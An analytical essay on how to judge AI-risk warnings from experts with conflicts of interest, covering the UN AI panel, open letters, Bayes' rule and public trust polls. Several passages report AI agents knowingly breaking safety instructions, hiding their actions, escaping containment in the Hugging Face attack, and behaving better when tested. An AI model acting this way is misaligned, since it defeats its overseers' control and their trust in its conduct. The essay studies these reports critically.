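The panel includes company employees, among them Joëlle Barral, a research head at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a Microsoft scientist, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows up to two members with the same affiliation. It requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest but does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.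 The European Commission (2025) set a stricter standard for the EU's own scientific panel on AI, saying that experts should be independent of every AI provider and that their declarations should be public.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the UN resolution left the AI panel's procedures undefined because governments could not agree on them. By contrast, the member states of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, decide its procedures, including its conflict-of-interest policy.

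An American official complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way", according to the Inquirer. She also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

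In July, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a more detailed critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their funding. They recommended publishing every member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and setting up a committee to decide when a member must stand aside. They stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence. Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel.

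They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The United Nations says that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. This gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC has over its most widely read text, although the panel's members still depend on governments for reappointment.

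The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. LawZero's donors show how such a tie can arise without a member owning any shares. Readers need to know which member has a conflict, how large it is, and whether that member helped write the relevant passage, although a conflict does not make a finding wrong. The resolution calls for donations to the panel to be public, but not donations to the laboratories where panel members work.

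### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises existing research, so it depends on what others publish. In its first report (2026), the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. It presented these findings as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in every detail. Tucker and colleagues thought it should have set out the disagreements instead. They also noticed that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers, even though it warned about developers assessing their own systems.

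The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed this in September with a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its first explanation, and the immediate lesson, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, a more serious concern, was that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about whether one would occur was no reason to assume that AI would stay controllable.

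At an event in New York the same day, a reporter asked panel members about Jacob Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Her job at Google DeepMind gives her an interest in calming people, but Ressa, who has no such job, also objected to apocalyptic language. Bengio wanted speakers to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. In July he had said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. The two statements are consistent, because he can think a catastrophe is possible without claiming to know it will happen.

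Some of the same people work on the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, so the two warnings are only partly independent. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the panel and also advised the report. A listener who puts some danger at 10% should raise her estimate to 50% after two fully independent warnings that each triple the odds, but only to 25% if the second warning just repeats the first. Here her estimate should fall somewhere in between, because the two groups still have mostly different members.

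### The October 2026 letter

On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries published an open letter about models capable of cyberattacks. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, were among them. As reported by the news agency dpa-AFX, they made three requests:

1. Organisations that develop, test or use such models should immediately adopt strict containment, and at first keep the models off outside networks by default.
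2. Governments and experts should establish an international body to set standards for alignment and for safer ways of giving models more access.
3. Organisations should have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Air gapping means keeping a computer physically or logically separate from outside networks. An effective air gap would have stopped the July attack, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face's servers. But air gapping also prevents a model from searching the web or downloading software, which many useful agents must do. The signers therefore treated it as a starting point, to be used until the new body agreed on something less restrictive.

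The letter asked more of companies than *Pacing the Frontier* had in July. Its first request was that they make an immediate and possibly expensive change, whereas the July signers had asked only the US government to act. The third request, for a public register, would also help outside experts do their own work by giving them cases to compare.

Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) noted that LeCun had not signed. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. But engineering failures are a good reason for better containment, so someone could accept his explanation and still support the first request.

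Four days before the letter came out, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a different view, telling Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Two weeks after the letter came out, the Federation of American Scientists cited it in a survey of proposals, but argued that no single proposal could deal with every risk.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

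Scientists from China and the West have met since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio and Russell convene the dialogues with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. All four also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Zhang too has worked in the industry, as president of Baidu, a Chinese company that trains large models.

At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avoid nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for emergency planning between countries and for research into verification. Hinton joined the meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, where the participants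 asked developers to provide assurance that their systems were safe before deploying them.

Like Pugwash, the dialogues bring together a small number of eminent people from rival powers. They are more public, however, because participants sign a joint statement after a meeting. Scientists who must defend every sentence of it at home will probably prefer general wording. The red lines describe forbidden behaviour, whereas Pugwash's "black boxes" were meant to detect violations and became part of Khrushchev's negotiating position. No government is known to have taken up an idea from the AI dialogues in the same way.

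### The Federation and the Bulletin today

Two of the atomic scientists' organisations now work on AI. One of them, the Federation of American Scientists, announced a new group of AI safety fellows on 26 October in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The fellows were chosen from 3,700 applicants and will write detailed proposals on subjects such as how the government should evaluate frontier models before using them.

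In 1948 the Federation was still deciding whether to rely on donors. It now relies on them, and the Future of Life Institute, which also funded LawZero, has paid for some of the Federation's work on AI and nuclear weapons. The Federation has a professional staff but no inside knowledge of frontier AI. It relied on Anthropic's description of its own model and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack to explain why the fellowship was needed.

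The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit that also depends on foundations and individual donors, covers AI alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. A board of experts now sets the Doomsday Clock and takes AI into account. In January 2026 it moved the hand to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The clock combines several dangers in one number, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. The Bulletin's articles are more useful for judging the danger from AI, and they include opposing views, such as Klyman and Piliero's case against comparing AI with the bomb.

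### Experts who reject or rank the risks differently

LeCun is the best-known scientific critic of the extinction warnings, but he is no longer an outsider in the way Bengio is. Reuters still described him as working for Meta in October 2026, although he had left at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company has raised about $1 billion and builds "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Since long before he founded it, LeCun has argued that language models such as ChatGPT will not lead to human-level intelligence, but the argument now also helps him sell an alternative.

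LeCun and Bengio disagree less about the Hugging Face attack than it seems, since the UN panel accepted that poor cybersecurity was part of the cause. They differ over what would happen if companies fixed it. LeCun's view implies that agents in properly sealed environments should cause little trouble, while Bengio's implies that agents will keep looking for ways around their instructions and that more capable ones will find them. Researchers could test part of this by placing agents in well-sealed environments and counting how often they knowingly break a rule. A low count would not be conclusive, because a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual.

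Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor disagree with Bengio for other reasons. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and dangerous uses face extra checks. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because even a very capable model needs access to money, machines or computer networks to do great harm, and people can control that access. They therefore favour making society more resilient over restricting who may build advanced models. A fast-spreading attack by agents is hard for them to explain, but they could answer that it succeeded because people had left the access open.

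Kapoor helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan advised on it. They had at least as much access to frontier models as most of their co-authors, and neither works for a developer. Their dissent is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance or company money.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that depends on foundation grants, thinks the emphasis on extinction distracts from present dangers. She trained as a safety engineer and has worked on nuclear plants. Safety engineers decide what failure rate is tolerable and must then show that a system meets it. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies have replaced such thresholds with weaker ones of their own, and that talk of an AI arms race helps the companies sell unreliable systems to armed forces. A model can already kill people by picking the wrong target,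 even if it isn't superintelligent and has no goals of its own.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Salvaggio (2026) made a related objection, that the definition of AI in the panel's first report left out the people who design and train the systems. He argued that policymakers who adopt the definition may overlook who is responsible for the harm. Bengio does not make this mistake when he raises concerns about agents adopting their own goals, since he blames the way companies train them. But a headline about an agent that "escaped" can easily leave out the company that connected it to a network.

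Khlaaf and Bengio would probably agree that companies should not judge their own safety. They disagree about which danger deserves the most attention, and the answer depends partly on values. Someone who gives great weight to a small chance of extinction will side with Bengio even if present harms are certain, while someone who doubts that anyone can estimate that chance will put more weight on harms people can already count.

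### The outside speakers and the four tests

| Speaker | Knowledge | Stake | Freedom | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Deep on neural networks; left Google in 2023 | Investment in Cohere; reputation | Retired and hard to punish | His account of learning is checkable; his extinction estimate is not |
| Bengio | Active researcher without a frontier company job | LawZero's funding, partly from investors in Anthropic | University post | Published research is checkable; long-term forecasts are not |
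| International AI Safety Report | Wide expertise, mostly from published work | Mixed; British government supplies much of the secretariat | Writers have the final say | References are open; individual disagreements are hard to see |
| UN panel | Wide expertise; some members work for developers | Members' interests disclosed to the UN, not necessarily to the public | No UN approval of findings; members serve fixed terms | Depends heavily on developers' evidence |
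| Signers of the October letter | Varied | Varied | Varied | Containment failures are checkable if reported |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and the West | Varied; some past company posts | Probably narrower for Chinese participants | Public statements; private discussions |
| Federation and Bulletin | Policy and nuclear expertise; no inside view of frontier AI | Donations and grants | No developer controls their publications | Articles are open; the clock setting is a judgement |
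| Narayanan and Kapoor | Active researchers without frontier company jobs | Academic reputation; a public position to defend | University posts | Rates of AI adoption are checkable over time |
| Khlaaf | Safety engineering, including nuclear plants | Foundation grants | No developer employs her | Failure rates are checkable where users share data |
| LeCun | Pioneer now building a different kind of AI | Founder of AMI Labs | Can speak freely, but has investors to satisfy | Future models will test his claims |

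## How listeners judge an expert with a stake

Almost everyone who knows enough about AI to give a useful warning has something to gain or lose by giving it, so listeners have to decide how much to discount each warning. Probability theory gives a rule for this, but psychologists have found that people adjust too little when they learn of a conflict of interest. With AI, listeners also disagree about whether a warning hurts the speaker's company or helps sell its product.

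### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a listener how to change her mind after hearing a warning:

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a piece of evidence is when the danger is real than when it is not. In an invented example, a listener who puts the chance of serious danger at 10% starts with odds of 1:9. A warning with a ratio of 1.2, from a speaker who profits from alarm, raises the listener's belief only to about 12%. If an employee is 10 times as likely to resign at a personal loss when the danger is real, the resignation raises the odds to 10:9 and the listener's belief to about 53%.

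If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener who put the chance of danger at 10% should stay at 10%. She should not drop to zero, because exposing the company's motives only removes a reason to believe in the danger.

### One resignation among a thousand

The rise to 53% applies only if the listener chose the employee in advance and then watched what she did, but people usually hear of an employee because she resigned.

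Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who decide independently. Each has a 5% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 0.5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio for any one employee's resignation is still 10. But at least one resignation is practically certain if the danger is real, and 99.3% likely (1 − 0.995^1000) if it is not. News that someone has resigned therefore raises the listener's belief in the danger only from 10% to 10.06%.

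The number of resignations is much more informative. The listener should expect about 50 if the danger is real and about five if it is not. For *k* resignations the likelihood ratio is

10^*k* × (0.95 ÷ 0.995)^(1000 − *k*),

which passes 1 between 19 and 20. Nineteen resignations would lower her belief to about 2%, and 22 would raise it to about 96%.

Real counts of departures are weaker evidence than this, because employees influence one another and several may leave after the same vesting date. A company known for its concern about safety may also attract people who are already worried and so lose more of them, even if the danger is small. Journalists report on the researchers who leave in alarm but rarely count those who stay.

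Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity, which is good evidence that he is sincere but, because of the selection problem, weaker evidence of danger. A better test would choose a group beforehand, such as everyone who leads a safety team at Anthropic, and count how many agree with him.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

People give extra weight to speakers who seem to argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read statements in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

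In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. A speaker with a "knowledge bias" has a one-sided view of the facts, while a speaker with a "reporting bias" is unwilling to say what he really thinks. Their participants learned about a speaker's background or audience, then read a speech in which he favoured protecting the environment over business interests. The speech persuaded them more when they had expected him to side with business.

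A company-employed AI researcher surrounded by worried colleagues may sincerely overestimate the danger, and one with unvested shares may keep her worries to herself. Resigning removes much of the pressure to stay quiet but does not correct the overestimate.

The experiments apply only partly to AI. Everybody could see that a criminal would benefit from weaker courts, but an AI chief executive's interest is less obvious. If he says his product might kill everyone, he seems to be arguing against his interest, unless the listener thinks that fear attracts investors. The same warning can therefore make him seem honest to one person and manipulative to another. The experiments also measured persuasion, so they do not show that people who argue against their interest are more often right.

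### Disclosing a conflict

Telling listeners about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were too high.

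Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough, so their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18. They also earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the expected discount, and may feel freer to mislead people they have warned.

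Unlike these advisers, AI researchers have reputations to protect and colleagues who can contradict them. But a listener judging a forecast of superintelligence is in a worse position than the estimators, who could at least see the jar. For example, publishing the interests of the UN panel's members would show readers who has a conflict, but not how far to discount that member's conclusions.

### Research that companies pay for

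*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing studies of drugs and medical devices by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

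Ordinary measures of quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still influence the result, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving an unwelcome finding unpublished. An AI company likewise decides which dangers to test for and which results to release.

The gap was far wider for tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the others.

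In all these cases companies had paid for good news about their products. The reviews are therefore a strong reason to doubt an AI company's claim that its own model is safe, but weak evidence about employees who call the product dangerous. Experts' views of the industry do seem to vary with where they work. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that about six in ten of the AI experts surveyed at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. Experts may have chosen employers to suit their opinions, so their jobs did not necessarily change their minds.

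### Whom the public trusts on AI

Americans trust independent scientists on AI more than they trust politicians. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The share was 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. For AI chief executives, 13% of respondents trusted them "a lot" and 34% did not trust them at all.

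The Washington AI Network, a discussion forum, released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The poll gave no figure for scientists who work at AI companies. These scientists belong to a trusted profession but work for distrusted companies, so the poll does not show how the public would rate them.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Yet 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a danger that some of those leaders had warned about. At least 47% must have had this concern while having little or no trust in the leaders. They may have believed the warning despite its source, or reached the same opinion through films or news of the Hugging Face attack.

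Warning about AI has not made the industry's leaders trusted. A CNBC/Generation Lab survey asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted various executives to act responsibly on AI. About 76% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. About 70% distrusted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who both opposed a coordinated slowdown. The survey apparently had no "don't know" option, since the answers for Microsoft's Satya Nadella (35% trust, 65% distrust) total 100%. Some respondents may have been judging executives they barely knew.

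The government is not much trusted either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust in institutions to use AI responsibly (the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who do not). AI companies scored −14, higher than news organisations (−22) or the federal government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten still thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

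Many Americans also accept company money in research. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 52% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46.5% for federal funding. Support for industry funding was 64.5% among those with the highest regard for science as an institution and 42% among those with the lowest. Supporters evidently did not see company money as a reason to reject the research outright, though they may not trust the results.

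These polls cover only the United States. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

The atomic scientists were warning about a weapon whose use had broad public support. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. AI researchers, by contrast, have an audience that is already uneasy about the technology. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither figure measures trust in the people giving the warning.

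### The charge that fear sells AI

By 2023, critics were calling warnings about AI a form of marketing. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) included several critics' responses to that May's extinction statement. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch noted that executives were happy to talk together about extinction but much less willing to discuss the harm their tools were already doing. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people". A month earlier, the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had explained that fear could bring in money because OpenAI needed to convince businesses that they would have to buy AI to survive the upheaval it would cause.

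An editorial in Nature, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, argued that talk of all-powerful AI encourages investment, pushes countries to race and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that company executives and technologists were dominating the debate. Such talk could have these effects even if every speaker were sincere.

The charge returned in September 2026, when Amodei, Sam Altman and others called for slower development. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the American housing crash, called their appeal self-serving. HK01's *AI末日論｜「大空頭」炮轟AI巨頭！嘴喊人類存亡 心裏是估值算盤* sets out his four reasons:

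1. Language models are not real AI and cannot become artificial general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Open-source models and other competitors are eroding OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead.
3. A reputation for building something dangerous helps to support a high share price.
4. Talk of extinction hides the industry's weakening growth.

Only the first of Burry's four claims is a reason to think AI is safe. It is a technical claim that researchers disagree about, and Burry's record as an investor gives him no special authority on it. The other three concern the companies' motives, and a listener who accepted them all would simply learn nothing from the warnings. The fourth fits Anthropic badly, since its revenue was growing very fast shortly before it went public.

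The second and third are more plausible. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, has also argued that large AI companies should not be able to use an antitrust exemption to keep out cheaper rivals. But Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years before its share sale. Tom's Guide also points out that a company can believe its warnings and profit from them.

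Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". Burry argued that the delay would strengthen the story that OpenAI's technology was extraordinarily powerful. But if listing and not listing both count as evidence of marketing, neither can help a listener decide whether the talk of safety is marketing.

Burry has interests of his own. According to wallstreet-online's *Burry wünscht sich den Crash*, he wrote on X that markets should fall sharply and prevent the two companies' listings, and he advises a new fund that profits when share prices fall. The fund looks for targets in areas such as health care, retail and small banks, so it is not a direct bet against AI companies, but a general crash would probably help it.

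International Business Times UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reported that Burry also cited John Ioannidis's 2005 essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Ioannidis used reasoning much like Bayes' rule to show that a surprising finding from a small or biased study is probably wrong, and that financial interests make this more likely. He did not argue that most science is fake. His argument applies equally to studies that find AI dangerous and studies that find it safe.

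### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026).

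The centre made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out:

- Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.
- In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate.
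- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mint names California and New York as the states concerned.

Readers can check the first two charges in Anthropic's own documents. The documents show that the company's conduct conflicts with some of its words, but not that its models are unusually dangerous. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test.

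Burry thinks the danger is invented, while many of the statement's signers think it is real and that Anthropic is making it worse. Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction who had mocked the centre's 2023 statement, signed this one. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, also signed it.

When people with opposing interests agree, a single shared bias is less likely to explain their agreement. But Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the statement was vague enough for almost anyone to sign. Verdon, for example, worries that Anthropic will use regulation to hold back its competitors, while other signers want much stricter regulation.

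Some signers also have ties to Anthropic's rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has advised xAI on safety. The title uses Elon Musk's favourite insult for Anthropic. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents a data centre to Anthropic, so it could lose money if Anthropic ran into trouble.

Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing funding or their relationship with Anthropic if they signed. If he is right, the list of signatories understates how many people agree. But outsiders cannot check his claim, and some people had other reasons not to sign. Nathan Lambert, who promotes open-weight models, said Anthropic was seeking power but found the statement too strong.

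Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The company's legal battle with the White House, which had demanded that it remove some restrictions on military use of its models, counts in its favour. A company that cared only about sales would probably have found it easier to give way. But the dispute may have helped its reputation with other customers, so refusing may have hurt it less than it seems.

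### Telling a sincere warning from promotion

A listener can look for evidence that would be much more likely under one explanation than under the other.

| Evidence | More likely if the warning is sincere | More likely if it is promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations | As alarmed as public statements, or more so | Calmer than public statements |
| Proposed rules | Costly to the speaker's own company | Costly mainly to rivals |
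| Promises that become expensive | The company keeps them | The company drops them |
| Content | Faults in today's products that others can test | The power of future products |
| Timing | Unrelated to share sales | Mostly around share sales |

Private conversations may be the best test of whether the warnings are marketing. Coxon said that many executives used milder words in the press than in private, when marketing would lead them to do the reverse. He may have been mistaken, or his experience may not be typical, but internal messages could show whether he was right. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s led to the release of documents showing that the companies had privately known much more about the harm of smoking than they admitted. California's case against OpenAI could also make internal records public.

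Anthropic's record on proposed rules is mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes that would weaken SB 1047, a California safety bill. After legislators adopted some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, which became law. A company might seek changes because a bill is badly written or because it would be expensive to obey, and a listener would have to study each amendment to tell which.

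The broken promise to pause is evidence against Anthropic, but it is not conclusive. A company that cares about profit would drop such a promise, and one that truly fears AI might too, if it decided that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. Anthropic's choices would be more informative if it had a clear lead or its main rivals agreed to slow down, because it could no longer say that a pause would be pointless.

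Most people don't have time for this kind of investigation. Kokal's *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* quotes Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, as saying in an interview that it was "very hard as an outsider to judge any of this". She also thought people should pay attention to more immediate problems, such as surveillance and environmental harm.

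### Why a sincere speaker can be wrong

A personal sacrifice, such as resigning, can prove that someone believes in a danger, but it is no better evidence of the danger than the belief itself. Suppose researchers come to believe in a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it is not. Even if a resignation proved that a researcher held this belief, it would only double the odds that the danger was real. A listener who had thought the danger 10% likely would now think it about 18% likely. For the resignation to multiply the odds by 10, researchers would have to be at least ten times as likely to believe in the danger when it was real as when it was not.

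People have made great sacrifices for mistaken predictions. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected Christ to return that October. AI researchers have far better evidence for their fears, but they can also share a mistake. They read the same papers and talk mostly to one another, and many joined their companies because they already thought AI would become extremely powerful.

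An expert's statement can be right even if the expert loses nothing by making it. Seitz and Bethe gave up no money to publish their forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and their forecast proved much more accurate than General Groves's. They explained their reasoning, so readers could judge it.
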